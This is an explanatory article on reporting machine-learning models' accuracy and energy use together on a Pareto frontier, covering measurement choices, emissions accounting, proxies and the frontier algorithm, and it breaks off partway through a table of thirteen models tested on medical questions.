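# Reporting model accuracy and energy use together on a Pareto frontier

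## Accuracy, energy and emissions in model evaluation

Machine-learning researchers usually compare models by accuracy, the share of test items a model gets right. For tasks without one right answer, such as translation, they use other scores where higher is better, and "accuracy" can refer to those too. When two models have nearly the same accuracy, one can still use many times more electricity than the other, and an accuracy ranking doesn't show this.

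Since 2019, a growing number of researchers have proposed reporting models' accuracy and energy use together. They usually plot energy on one axis and accuracy on the other, with one point per model, and mark the Pareto frontier, which consists of the models that no other model in the set beats on both measures.

### Benchmarks and leaderboards

A benchmark is a standard test for models. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) divide it into four parts: a learning problem, which defines what the model must predict; a dataset split into training and evaluation portions; a metric; and a public leaderboard that ranks models by score. Their example is MNIST, a 1998 collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. The model must identify each digit, and the metric is the share it identifies correctly. The best methods now reach about 99.87%, so researchers consider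 MNIST solved.

Without separate evaluation data, a model could score well by memorising the answers. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) summarises the rule that model builders may do anything they like with the training data and compete on the test data. The arrangement dates from the late 1980s, when DARPA, the US defence research agency, wanted to know whether the AI projects it funded were making progress. It released data for concrete problems and scored the competing systems on data their builders had not seen.

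Leaderboards for large language models (LLMs), the text-generating models behind chatbots, typically list a score, such as accuracy, and a rank, as *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) describes. One early example, the Open LLM Leaderboard, put the same questions in the same order to every model. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, note that capability leaderboards typically still report benchmark scores without measured energy.

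### Training, inference and electricity

In training, a developer adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to fit the training data. Inference means running the trained model to get answers. Training uses energy once, or a few thousand times counting all the experiments, while inference uses energy every time the model answers a question.

Watts measure the rate at which a machine uses electricity, and watt-hours (Wh) measure the amount it has used. A chip that draws 300 watts for one hour uses 300 Wh. A thousand watt-hours make a kilowatt-hour (kWh), the unit on a household electricity bill. An energy figure reveals little about a model unless the reader knows what work the model did, so the useful measure is energy per task, with the task stated. For example, *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues,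 2025) estimates that the median text prompt to the Gemini assistant uses 0.24 Wh.

*Tug of Watts* (Sudhi, Billi and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of how the energy used for training and inference adds up. Training Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, further on medical exam questions used 2.75 kWh. Each run of the resulting model through a test set of several thousand questions then used 0.089 kWh. After 31 such runs, inference has used more energy than the extra training, though this comparison excludes the original training of Qwen3-14B. Inference can also use more energy than training across a whole company. Yang and Armour cite a 2022 figure that around three fifths of the energy Google reports for machine learning goes to inference. Elsworth and colleagues describe attention shifting from training to inference as assistants came to serve billions of prompts.

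### From energy to emissions

Converting electricity use into greenhouse gas emissions takes two steps. The first is to account for the electricity a data centre uses for cooling and power conversion. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) defines a data centre's power usage effectiveness (PUE) as its total energy divided by the energy its computers use, so a lower value means less waste. At a PUE of 1.5, every kilowatt-hour of computing requires another half a kilowatt-hour of overhead. The Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) reports an average of 1.52 across the facilities in a 2026 survey. The average falls to 1.36 if larger facilities count in proportion to their size, and new ones routinely report 1.3 or lower.

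The other step accounts for the power grid. Carbon intensity is the number of grams of CO2-equivalent emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity at a given place and time, where "equivalent" means that other greenhouse gases, such as methane, count according to their warming effect. Coal plants push it up, while hydroelectric and nuclear plants push it down. Putting the steps together:

emissions = energy used by the computers × PUE × carbon intensity

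For example, Sudhi and colleagues measured 0.077 kWh for one run of Qwen3-14B through their test questions before the model's extra medical training. With the average PUE of 1.52, the data centre uses 0.077 × 1.52 = 0.117 kWh. The emissions depend on where the data centre is. The carbon intensities below are 2025 averages from *Electricity 2026* (2026), the yearly electricity report of the International Energy Agency (IEA).

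| Grid | Carbon intensity (g CO2/kWh) | Emissions for one run (g) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| European Union | 170 | 20 |
| World average | 435 | 51 |
| China | 530 | 62 |
| India | 695 | 81 |

Emissions differ fourfold across the rows, although the model, the questions and the energy are the same. Sudhi and colleagues report 29 g for this run. They cite a grid carbon intensity of 328 g/kWh for Germany, where they work, and if they used that value, their figure implies a PUE of about 1.15. So a reader who sees only the emissions of two models measured in different places cannot tell whether the lower figure comes from the model, the building or the grid.

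### Where the call for joint reporting came from

Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, applied this formula to the training of well-known natural language processing (NLP) models. They ran models for up to a day on their own hardware, sampled the power draw of processors and memory, and took the full training times from the original publications. Training BERT, a Google language model from 2018, took 79 hours on a machine with 64 graphics processors (GPUs) that drew about 12 kW, for a total of about 950 kWh. A PUE of 1.58, the global average at the time, raises this to about 1,500 kWh. At the US average of 0.954 pounds of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, this emits a little over 1,400 pounds (650 kg) of CO2, which they likened to a trans-American flight.

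*Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019) estimated that one neural architecture search at Google, in which a program trains thousands of candidate designs and keeps the best, emitted 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of CO2 equivalent. That is about five times the lifetime emissions of a car, for a gain of 0.1 points in BLEU, a score for translation quality. The estimate was far too high. Patterson and colleagues explained in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) that the calculation treated every trial as a run of the large version of the model, with batches eight times bigger than those the Google team had used. It also assumed standard GPUs in an average US data centre. They put the search's emissions at 3.2 tonnes, about a ninetieth of the original estimate, and *Primer* (2021) repeats their figure.

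The error in Strubell and colleagues' estimate is, if anything, an argument for joint reporting. They had found no public figures for the power draw of Google's own chips, so they estimated the energy use from step counts and guesses about the set-up. A measurement from the people who ran the search would have settled how much energy it used.

Strubell and colleagues asked researchers who propose a model to report its training time and its sensitivity to hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, so that others can weigh the model's accuracy against the resources needed to train it. They also wanted a standard, hardware-independent measure of training time.

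*Green AI* (2019), by Roy Schwartz, Jesse Dodge, Noah Smith and Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, took up both points a month later. The paper proposed judging research on efficiency as well as accuracy, and used the name "Red AI" for work that gets better results by using massive computing power. The four researchers called such work valuable and did not want to abolish it, but they objected that it crowded out everything else.

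"Green AI" sampled 60 papers from three leading conferences and recorded the main contribution each paper claimed. Accuracy was the target in 90% of the papers from ACL (language), 80% from NeurIPS (machine learning in general) and 75% from CVPR (computer vision). Only 10% of the ACL papers and 20% of the CVPR papers argued for a new efficiency result. The NeurIPS share was higher, at 55%, largely because many of its papers contain theoretical results about how fast a method learns. The sample is small, about twenty papers per conference if split evenly, so the differences between the conferences mean little. However, the overall lean towards accuracy is too strong to be an accident of sampling.

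They then wrote down what makes a result expensive:

Cost(R) ∝ E · D · H

The cost of producing a result R is proportional to E × D × H, where E is the cost of processing a single example, D is the size of the training dataset and H is the number of hyperparameter experiments. Doubling any one of the three doubles the cost. Schwartz and colleagues present this as a simplification, since it ignores factors such as how many times the developer passes over the training data, but it shows how much the cost of a single training run can leave out. Strubell and colleagues had earlier counted 4,789 training jobs over 172 days in the logs of one of their own projects. They estimated that the electricity for all of them cost $9,870, against $5 for training one model. Once a model is in service, D and H no longer add to the cost, and the running cost is E times the number of questions that users ask.

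"Green AI" suggests that conferences could require papers to plot accuracy against the amount of computation used and against training set size. It also asks researchers to publish the "price tag" of finding, training and running a model. In its comparison of several image-recognition models, moving from ResNet to its successor, ResNeXt, took almost 35% more computation and raised accuracy by 0.5%.

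"Green AI" looks for a cost measure that stays the same across laboratories, dates and machines, and it rejects energy because energy use varies with hardware. Carbon emissions are what one ultimately wants to reduce, but they depend on the local grid, so researchers in different places cannot compare them. Electricity use does not depend on the grid, and GPUs often report it, but the same model uses different amounts on different hardware. Running time also depends on the hardware, and on whatever else the machine is doing. The number of parameters is independent of the machine, but models differ in how much work they do with each parameter. AlexNet, an image model from 2012, has more parameters than ResNet but needs far fewer operations.

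Schwartz and colleagues argued that the number of floating-point operations (FPO), the additions and multiplications a computer performs to produce a result, tracks both energy and running time. Researchers can calculate this number from the model's structure without measuring anything, and it is the same on every machine. Schwartz and colleagues conceded that it leaves out memory use, and that two implementations of the same model can do very different amounts of work.

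Whether an operation count is the right measure depends on its purpose. A researcher comparing a new design with an old one has good reason to exclude the effects of hardware. But someone running the model pays for the electricity their machine uses, which the operation count alone does not determine.

*Counting Carbon* (Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia, 2023) estimated the training emissions of 95 models, using details obtained by writing to the first author of each of 500 papers. It plotted these emissions against benchmark performance for four tasks, including image classification and translation, and drew a Pareto front through each plot. Higher emissions went systematically with higher accuracy only in image classification. These are early examples of the kind of plot that *Green AI* had asked for, but they have the weakness that Schwartz and colleagues had warned about, because emissions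 depend on the electricity grid as well as the model. Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia give the example of a single GPU that draws 300 watts for 100 hours, which emits 15 kg on a grid at 500 g/kWh and 3 kg on one at 100 g/kWh. A model can therefore move along the emissions axis, and on or off the front, because its developer chose a different data centre.

Fischer, Jakobs and Morik (2023), in *Energy Efficiency Considerations for Popular AI Benchmarks*, wanted something simpler to read than a plot, so they adapted the European Union's energy labels for household appliances. They rated each method from A to E on power draw, running time, accuracy and several other quantities, and combined the ratings into one overall grade. They also plotted power draw against a quality score, but gave the grade more prominence.

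By 2025 and 2026, plots of accuracy against energy had become common, mostly for LLMs and mostly using measured inference energy. Yang and Armour plot 86 open models this way, *Tug of Watts* includes a plot for medical questions, and *HoliBench* (2026) has one for a summarisation task. The frontier in *Attention to Detail* (2026) also includes latency, the time a user waits for an answer. Papers differ on how to use the accuracy and energy figures. Yang and Armour keep them separate and report the frontier, because a ratio of the two can favour low-energy models with poor accuracy. Sudhi and colleagues also draw a frontier, but they object that it doesn't distinguish between the models that are off it, so they use a score that combines accuracy and energy.

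Results from three models tested without extra medical training illustrate the choice between publishing a benchmark as a ranking, a single score or a Pareto frontier. Qwen3-14B answered 74.7% of the questions correctly and used 77 Wh for the run. Llama-3.1-8B got 69.6% with 38 Wh, and Gemma-3-4B got 55.2% with 46 Wh. A ranking by accuracy puts Qwen first but omits that it used about twice as much energy as Llama. A single score puts either Qwen or Llama first, depending on how its formula weighs accuracy against energy. A frontier excludes Gemma, which was less accurate than Llama and used more energy, and leaves the user to choose between the other two.

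## What an energy figure for a model measures

Llama's 38 Wh and Qwen's 77 Wh are figures for one set of medical questions in one test set-up, and both would change with other questions or hardware. A model's energy use therefore has no definite value until a report specifies the unit of work, the equipment included in the total, the hardware, how many requests the hardware handles at once, how much text the model writes, and the measuring instrument. Some of these choices change the result by a factor of two, others by a factor of several hundred.

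### The unit of work

LLMs read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Researchers report energy per token, per query or per completed task, either in watt-hours or in joules (3,600 J make 1 Wh). The choice can reverse a comparison. Suppose that model A is wordy and usually right, while model B is terse and usually wrong:

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Energy per token | 1 J | 3 J |
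| Tokens per answer | 2,000 | 300 |
| Energy per query | 0.56 Wh | 0.25 Wh |
| Accuracy | 90% | 30% |
| Energy per correct answer | 0.62 Wh | 0.83 Wh |

A uses less energy per token and per correct answer, while B uses less per query. The numbers are invented, but real models differ in the same way. Yang and Armour measured roughly 3 J per token for Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, which writes relatively short answers, while Gemma-4-26B-A4B wrote many tokens using little energy for each. On each machine, models near the top of the range used 3 to 10 times as much energy per token as those near the bottom. Energy per token had almost no correlation with the number of tokens a model wrote, so neither can be used to estimate the other.

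Energy per token isn't constant for one model. When Yang and Armour allowed longer outputs, each late token took 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy. As a model's working memory of the text grows, fewer requests fit on the chip together. The shorter answers have also finished by the end of a test, so the chip produces fewer tokens at a time while still drawing a lot of power.

Energy per query avoids these problems but counts wrong answers the same as right ones, which energy per correct answer corrects. Yang and Armour found that models scoring above 80% on AIME, a mathematics competition, used 1.5 to 50 Wh per correct answer, depending on the model and the machine. Dividing by accuracy assumes that a user can recognise a wrong answer and try again, which is reasonable for code with automatic tests but much less so for medical advice. *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference* (2026) reports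 energy both per trial and per successful task, and applies a minimum quality requirement because otherwise a model that uses little energy but often fails could score well.

Energy per attempt is the better unit for a plot with accuracy on the other axis. Energy per correct answer already depends on accuracy, so the plot would count accuracy twice. Yang and Armour's frontiers accordingly use energy per attempt.

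### The boundary

The measurement boundary determines which equipment counts. Elsworth and colleagues added up four components for the median Gemini text prompt in May 2025:

| Component | Energy per prompt (Wh) |
| --- | --- |
| AI chips while working | 0.14 |
| Processors and memory of the host computers | 0.06 |
| Idle machines kept ready for peaks and failures | 0.02 |
| Cooling, power conversion and other overhead | 0.02 |
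| Total | 0.24 |

Google also calculated a narrower figure, to resemble earlier benchmarks, and got 0.10 Wh. This figure counts only the AI chips and uses data only from the most energy-efficient tenth of Google's data centres. Across all the data centres, the chips alone used 0.14 Wh. So choosing the most efficient sites lowers the figure by a factor of 1.4, and counting only the chips lowers it by a further factor of 1.7.

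Even the full figure leaves out the networks that carry the prompt, the user's own device and the training of the model. It is also an unusual median, because Elsworth and colleagues ranked the models behind Gemini by average energy per prompt and took the average for the model that served the middle prompt. They chose a median because a few prompts, some very long and some going to little-used models, consume a disproportionate share of the energy. Multiplying 0.24 Wh by the number of prompts would therefore probably underestimate the total.

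Most published comparisons of open models, including Yang and Armour's, count only the GPU's energy. A reader who wants the total has to scale that figure up, and sources differ on the multiplier. Google's data imply 1.72. The AI Energy Score, a public leaderboard of energy measurements, suggests adding 30% for processors and memory and then applying a PUE of 1.2, for a multiplier of 1.56. *MIT Technology Review* doubled the GPU figure.

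GPU-only figures leave out the energy used by idle machines, which is unlikely to be proportional to the energy a model uses to answer prompts. If it were proportional, including it would scale every model's energy by the same factor and would not change which models are on the Pareto frontier. But a model with few users still needs machines on standby, and their energy is spread over fewer prompts. GPU-only figures can therefore compare models under the same load, but they favour unpopular models in a comparison of actual services.

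### Hardware and batching

Yang and Armour ran the same models on different machines. Energy use varied by a factor of 0.5 to 2.2 between machines, but the order of the models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.99, where 1 means an identical order. Watt-hours measured on one machine are therefore a poor guide to consumption on another, but they are a good guide to how the models will rank there. This holds for machines running the same software at full load.

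Batching, or processing several requests at once, matters at least as much. A GPU's power draw rises much less than its output as requests are added, so each request uses less energy. *How Hungry is AI?* (Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues, 2025) estimated the effect for GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model. Going from 4 simultaneous requests to 8 cut the energy per prompt by about 45%, and going from 8 to 16 cut it by another 43%, for a total saving of nearly 70%.

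These numbers come from a formula and not from a meter. Each request gets a share of the server's power:

share = (GPUs in use × fraction of full power they draw) / (GPUs in the server × batch size)

When all eight GPUs handle a batch of 4 requests, they draw 40–55% of full power, so each request accounts for 10–13.5% of the maximum GPU power. With 8 requests, they draw 45–60%, and each request's share falls to 5.5–7.5%. The saving per request is slightly under half because the total power draw rises. Jegham and colleagues changed only the batch size and the power draw that goes with it. In practice, larger batches can also slow down each answer, which would make the saving smaller.

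Benchmarks handle batching in opposite ways. The AI Energy Score sends one request at a time. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, says in the benchmark's documentation that this removes one source of variation between tests. Elsworth and colleagues object that a production system would hardly ever run this way, and they expect it to inflate the energy per prompt. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025), from a University of Michigan group, instead imitates a busy server in a steady state. Yang and Armour do the same by keeping a queue of requests waiting and discarding measurements from the first 10% and last 15% of the serving period, when the machine is filling up or emptying.

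The choice can matter a great deal. For Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, Elsworth and colleagues found published results of about 580 and about 3,600 prompts per kilowatt-hour, or 1.7 Wh and 0.28 Wh per prompt, a sixfold difference. The software that produced the newer AI Energy Score results can run models directly or through a production server, and according to PyPI's page for *AI Energy Benchmarks*, the two kinds of result are not directly comparable. Running one request at a time is a fair way to compare models, but models that can fit more requests into memory gain more from batching, so the ranking may change at full load.

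The name of a model doesn't specify its numerical precision either. Yang and Armour found that storing weights in a more compact 8-bit format cut GPU energy by roughly a quarter, with no measurable change in the average score. *Token Arena* (2026) found undisclosed compression of this type among commercial services, and found that services offering the same model differed enough to be treated as separate entries. An energy figure for "Llama" may therefore apply only to one company's way of running it.

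### Output length and reasoning modes

Many recent models have a reasoning mode, in which they produce much more text by writing out intermediate steps before they answer. AI World's *How output length shapes AI's energy footprint* (2025) notes that reasoning models typically write more tokens per answer, and Michigan Engineering (2026) names the number of generated tokens as a key factor in a model's energy use.

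The AI Energy Score leaderboard contains some extreme cases. It gives each model one to five stars for its GPU energy per 1,000 queries, and several models that the project tested in December 2025 have two entries:

| Model | Without reasoning (Wh per 1,000 queries) | With reasoning (Wh per 1,000 queries) | Multiple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 11.83 | 546.99 | 46 |
| Hunyuan-1.8B-Instruct | 4.20 | 1,478.96 | 352 |
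| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 18.42 | 9,461.61 | 514 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 18.35 | 12,791.22 | 697 |

Reasoning changes how models rank by energy use, as well as how much they use. Hunyuan uses about a third as much energy as Qwen without reasoning, but nearly three times as much with it. SmolLM3 and Phi-4 use similar amounts without reasoning, but SmolLM3 uses a third more with it, although Phi-4 is several times larger.

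Press reports disagreed about the average multiple across the project's 40 models. Bloomberg Government's *The Rise of AI Reasoning Models Comes With a Big Energy Tradeoff* (2025) put it at 100 on 4 December 2025. A day later, the *Fortune* version by Metz and Bass (2025), *The rise of AI reasoning models comes with a big energy tradeoff*, put it at 30. The text is otherwise nearly the same, so the later number looks like a correction. The average compares reasoning models with a group that includes models with no reasoning ability, so neither number describes the effect of switching a typical model from one mode to the other. All four models in the table have multiples above 30.

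Yang and Armour found a much smaller increase. In 44 comparisons of the same model on the same machine, reasoning multiplied energy use by about 3.7 on average. The gap most likely comes from the length of the answers without reasoning. Logs on Hugging Face of AI Energy Score test runs from October 2024 include a setting that makes the model write exactly ten tokens per query. If the December 2025 tests kept this limit for ordinary text generation, the multiple of 514 for Phi-4 compares a ten-token fragment with a full answer and all the reasoning before it. Yang and Armour let models finish in both modes, up to a cap of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens depending on the benchmark, and a model can write a long solution even without reasoning.

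Another leaderboard entry supports this explanation. Gemma-3-4b-pt is a base model without a reasoning mode, yet it appears in the reasoning list at 11,811 Wh, 343 times its other figure. The increase can't come from reasoning, but longer outputs can explain it.

How much reasoning multiplies a model's energy use depends heavily on what the model does when it isn't reasoning, and also on how much reasoning the user asks for. Metz and Bass report 8,504 Wh for OpenAI's largest gpt-oss model on its "high" setting and 5,313 Wh on "low", a factor of only 1.6. Yang and Armour therefore treat each mode as a separate entry, so their 86 models make 134 configurations. The output cap should be stated too, because raising it let some models finish answers that had been cut off, which improved their scores but used up to 6.1 times as much energy.

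### Instruments

Most of these figures come from a power sensor on the GPU. Software reads the sensor at intervals, multiplies each reading by the time since the previous one, and adds up the results. Two hundred readings of 300 W, each covering a tenth of a second, make 6,000 J, or about 1.7 Wh.

The AI Energy Score uses CodeCarbon, an open-source package that gets GPU power from NVIDIA's command-line tool nvidia-smi. CodeCarbon also reports energy for the processor and memory, but those values can be much rougher. In the October 2024 logs, GPU power ranges from 78 W to 390 W, while processor power is exactly 120 W in every entry. The processor energy is almost certainly an assumed power multiplied by the running time, and in one run it made up nearly a quarter of the total. The project uses only GPU energy for its ratings, so this assumption doesn't affect them.

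The same logs contain a more basic fault. The program calculated the energy for writing the output by subtracting the energy for reading the prompts from the energy for the whole job. In one run of a ten-run test, the whole-job measurement evidently failed, and the energy for writing came out at −0.051 kWh. In another, the measurement for reading the prompts was zero, so the program assigned all the energy to writing. The averages include both runs and are about 10% too low as a result. This was a trial, not a leaderboard entry, but it shows that repeating a measurement ten times helps only if someone checks the individual runs.

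About two thirds of the energy in the ten-token trial went into reading the prompts, which average about 370 tokens, so the result gives little information about the energy used to generate text.

Researchers at Munich University of Applied Sciences' MUC.DAI centre found that the running energy counters on NVIDIA GPUs often return out-of-date values when software reads them at intervals shorter than 100 milliseconds, though this varies by platform. They recommend adding up power readings over time instead, unless someone has validated the counter. Intel's processor counters were steady at intervals of 10 milliseconds or longer. A short query can begin and end between two sensor updates, so it's safer to measure the total energy of many queries and divide by the number of queries.

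A hot GPU draws more power than a cool one for the same computation, according to The ML.ENERGY Newsletter's *Thermally Stable GPU Energy Profiling* (2026), so the length of a measurement and the pause before the next one both affect the result. If a researcher tests two models back to back, the second runs on a warmer chip and may look less efficient than it is. The problem is worst for short tests. It hardly matters when models differ by several hundred per cent, but it could change the order of two models that are a few per cent apart. Zeus, the ML.ENERGY group's measurement software, now includes a profiler that controls for temperature.

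### Operation counts and other proxies

The count of floating-point operations, which Schwartz and colleagues proposed using, needs no measurement, but it is an unreliable substitute for measured energy. It assumes that each operation takes a fixed time, so that twice as many operations take twice as long and use twice the energy. This assumption fails because a GPU performs thousands of operations in parallel, and some arrangements of the same work are easier to run in parallel than others.

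Barba Roque and Cruz (2026), in *FLOPs vs Real Work*, tested this on convolutional layers, the parts of an image model that slide small filters across a picture. The number of operations in a layer is

operations = 2 × filter height × filter width × input channels × image height × image width × output channels

Doubling the image width while halving the output channels leaves a convolutional layer's operation count unchanged. Asperti and colleagues found that layers with equal counts can take very different times to run. Layers with larger images and fewer channels ran faster, and layers with larger filters ran slower. Their study used a laptop GPU from 2019 with 1,024 cores. Barba Roque and Cruz later repeated the experiments on an RTX 4090 with 16,384 cores, timing each arrangement 2,000 times, and confirmed the main result.

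Barba Roque and Cruz had less success with the remedy proposed by Asperti and colleagues, which multiplies the operation count by a correction factor that depends on image size and filter size, with constants fitted to each GPU. On the newer GPU, running time jumped and oscillated as the layers grew, and the corrected formula generally underestimated it. They also had to guess several details, because the original study hadn't published its code for timing or fitting. A formula that worked on one machine may therefore need rebuilding for the next. Their experiment measured the running time of single layers, not the energy use of whole models, so it bears on energy only indirectly.

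For LLMs, a more direct objection to operation counts is that they leave out memory use, as Schwartz and colleagues conceded. To generate text, a model has to fetch its parameters from memory for every token, and with few simultaneous requests this data movement is often the bottleneck. Yang and Armour cite *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani et al., 2022) among the earlier papers that caution against treating any one proxy as a universal measure of efficiency.

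They also tested two other proxies against their own measurements. The number of active parameters had a rank correlation with energy of 0.28 to 0.52, depending on the machine. The number of generated tokens had a higher correlation, 0.70 to 0.79, but ranking models by it still put 18–24% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 50% for guessing. Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-4-E2B generated almost the same number of tokens on the same GPU, but their energy use differed by a factor of 23.

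A proxy that ranks a fifth of model pairs in the wrong order can easily mark the wrong models as efficient when a published comparison uses it as the energy axis.

### Estimating closed models

Outsiders can't directly measure the energy use of models that companies offer only over the internet. Mosharaf Chowdhury of the ML.ENERGY group told Michigan Engineering that nobody was releasing direct measurements of AI power use. Google's paper is a partial exception because it describes its method in detail, but it covers one product, not individual models. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a figure of 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT prompt but didn't explain what it included.

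Jegham and colleagues estimate closed models from the outside. They take the speed of a service from public tests, guess which hardware it runs on, and calculate:

energy = (output tokens / tokens per second + latency) × power share of the request × PUE

Suppose a service has a latency, meaning the wait before the first token, of half a second and then writes 300 tokens at 100 tokens per second, so the request takes 3.5 seconds. Jegham and colleagues assume a server that draws up to 10.2 kW, and for a large model with 8 simultaneous requests, each request accounts for roughly 6.4% of this, or 650 W. Over 3.5 seconds, the request uses 0.63 Wh, which rises to 0.71 Wh with their PUE of 1.12 for Microsoft's data centres. If the service wrote tokens twice as fast, the estimate would drop to 0.41 Wh.

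The estimate therefore measures the speed of a service as much as the energy of a model. Jegham and colleagues assumed the same hardware for Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3, which both have 70 billion parameters. For a short prompt, they estimated 1.10 Wh for Llama 3.1 and 0.25 Wh for Llama 3.3. For a long prompt, they estimated 11.6 Wh and 1.6 Wh. Since the assumptions about power are the same, almost all of the difference must come from how fast the two services responded.

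Guesses about hardware can also determine which of two models appears to use more energy. GPT-4o mini was slower on OpenAI's own service than on Microsoft's, so Jegham and colleagues concluded that OpenAI ran it on older A100 chips. As a result, their estimate for long prompts was higher for GPT-4o mini (2.1 Wh) than for the larger GPT-4o (1.8 Wh). That order may be wrong if the guess about the chips is wrong. Some of their estimates also have wide margins, such as 21.4 ± 14.3 Wh for a medium-length prompt to OpenAI's o3.

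EcoLogits, an open-source calculator, estimates energy from benchmark data instead of the speed of a live service. According to Elsworth and colleagues, it predicts GPU power with a regression (a formula fitted to measured data), models processors and memory separately, and uses an average PUE to account for the building. Its estimate for a 50-token reply was 1.83 to 6.95 Wh. The low end is more than seven times Google's figure for a median prompt, though the two figures are for different models and prompts. Elsworth and colleagues consider published estimates, which vary by about an order of magnitude, too far apart for users to learn much from them.

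These methods give a rough idea of scale and are often the best available for closed models. A plot that mixes estimates with metered results should at least mark the estimates, since their error can be larger than the gap between two models.

### Energy or carbon on the axis

Emissions, which some readers might prefer to energy use, depend on the grid as well as the model. They also depend on the accounting method, because the same electricity can have two carbon intensities. Google's 2024 average was 345 g/kWh based on the grids where its data centres operate, and 94 g/kWh after subtracting the clean electricity it had bought. The electricity for a median Gemini prompt therefore accounts for either 0.083 g or 0.023 g of CO2-equivalent, and Google reports the lower figure. The lower intensity was 135 g/kWh a year earlier, so a model's reported emissions could fall by 30% in a year without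 any change to the model or its energy use.

Energy use also depends on circumstances such as the hardware, which is why Schwartz and colleagues rejected it as a measure. But Yang and Armour's measurements answer much of that objection, since moving to another machine changed the watt-hours and left the order of the models nearly intact. Running models on different grids, by contrast, can put them in any order by carbon emissions. Readers can also convert an energy figure to emissions themselves, by multiplying it by the PUE and carbon intensity of the place where they would run the model.

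An energy figure leaves out the emissions from making the hardware. Elsworth and colleagues attribute 0.010 g of the roughly 0.033 g of emissions per Gemini prompt to sources other than purchased electricity, mainly the manufacture of chips and servers. A model that needs more machines for the same watt-hours causes more of these emissions, but an energy axis doesn't show the difference.

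## Dominance and the Pareto frontier

Once every model in a set has accuracy and energy figures for the same work on the same machine, finding the Pareto frontier takes one definition and a short calculation.

### Dominance

Write a(M) for the accuracy of a model M and e(M) for its energy per task. Model A dominates model B if

a(A) ≥ a(B) and e(A) ≤ e(B), with at least one of the two inequalities strict.

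Model A dominates model B if A is at least as accurate as B, uses no more energy, and is strictly better on at least one of the two. The Pareto frontier of a set of models is the subset that no other model in the set dominates.

The idea comes from economics, where a distribution of goods is Pareto efficient if nobody can gain without someone else losing. It is named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, who introduced the theory in 1896, according to *Multi-and many-objective optimization*, a review of methods for designing drugs. Emmerich and Deutz (2018), in *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization*, note that Francis Edgeworth had mentioned the idea earlier. Engineers later applied it to designs, replacing people with measures such as cost and quality. For models, the measures are accuracy and energy use. A model is on the frontier if no other model in the set improves one measure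 without worsening the other.

A model can be on the Pareto frontier and still be a bad model, just as a distribution of wealth can be Pareto efficient and still be terrible. If one person owns everything, the distribution is efficient because taking anything away makes that person worse off. *Profiling Lightweight Large Language Models* (Harada, Alba and Luque, 2026) measured six small language models on a desktop processor without a GPU. The smallest, TinyLlama, scored 9.6% on a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, which is about what guessing would achieve. It is still on the paper's frontier because no other model had lower running costs.

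Emmerich and Deutz classify dominance as a strict partial order: no model dominates itself, and if A dominates B and B dominates C, then A dominates C. Dominance therefore can't form a cycle, so in every finite set of models, at least one is on the frontier, and every model off the frontier is dominated by one on it. A reader can find a dominating frontier model by starting at the excluded model and repeatedly moving to any model that dominates the current one, until none does.

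Dominance is a partial order because it leaves many pairs of models unranked. If model A is more accurate than model B but uses more energy, neither dominates the other.

### Finding the frontier

The procedure for two measures has three steps:

1. Sort the models by energy, lowest first. Where two use the same energy, put the more accurate one first.
2. Keep the first model and note its accuracy as the best so far.
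3. Go through the rest in order. If a model's accuracy is higher than the best so far, keep it and update the best. Otherwise, discard it.

This works because a model that dominates another always comes before it in the sorted list. When the procedure reaches a model, it has already checked every model that could dominate that one, and it only needs to store the highest accuracy among them.

Comparing every pair of models gives the same answer, but the work grows with the square of the number of models, N. With sorting, it grows as N log N, as Watanabe (2023), in *Python Tool for Visualizing Variability of Pareto Fronts over Multiple Runs*, and Emmerich and Deutz both note. The difference hardly matters for a leaderboard, since 13 models make only 78 pairs, but it does for software that searches huge numbers of candidate designs.

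### Thirteen models on medical questions

In *Tug of Watts*, the source of the Llama, Qwen and Gemma figures above, Sudhi and colleagues tested five Qwen3 models, three Llama 3 models and five Gemma models, with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Each model answered the same multiple-choice questions from four medical test sets (MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and the medical subjects of MMLU, a general test), with no worked examples in the prompt. All the models ran on one NVIDIA A40 GPU.

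CodeCarbon sampled the machine's power every 15 seconds and estimated the processors' share with a formula:

processor power = 450 W × (0.1 + 0.9 × load³)

This gives 45 W at idle and 96 W at half load. CodeCarbon also estimated memory power from the amount installed. The totals therefore cover more equipment than GPU-only figures, but they are partly modelled.

In three of the four test sets, the test program chose the listed option that each model gave the highest probability, so the models didn't write answers. Most of the energy therefore probably went into reading questions, and the models could rank differently on work that involves long answers.

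The table lists the 13 models before any extra medical training, in the order the procedure checks them. Energy is the total for one run through all the questions. Each accuracy figure has a standard error of about three points.

| Model | Energy (Wh) | Accuracy (%) | Best accuracy so far (%) | Models that dominate it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 12 | 40.69 | 40.69 | None (frontier) |
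| Gemma-3-270M | 15 | 24.89 | 40.69 | Llama-3.2-1B |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22 | 60.87 | 60.87 | None (frontier) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 22 | 48.73 | 60.87 | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 23 | 54.83 | 60.87 | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Gemma-3-1B | 23 | 27.30 | 60.87 | Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-1.7B |
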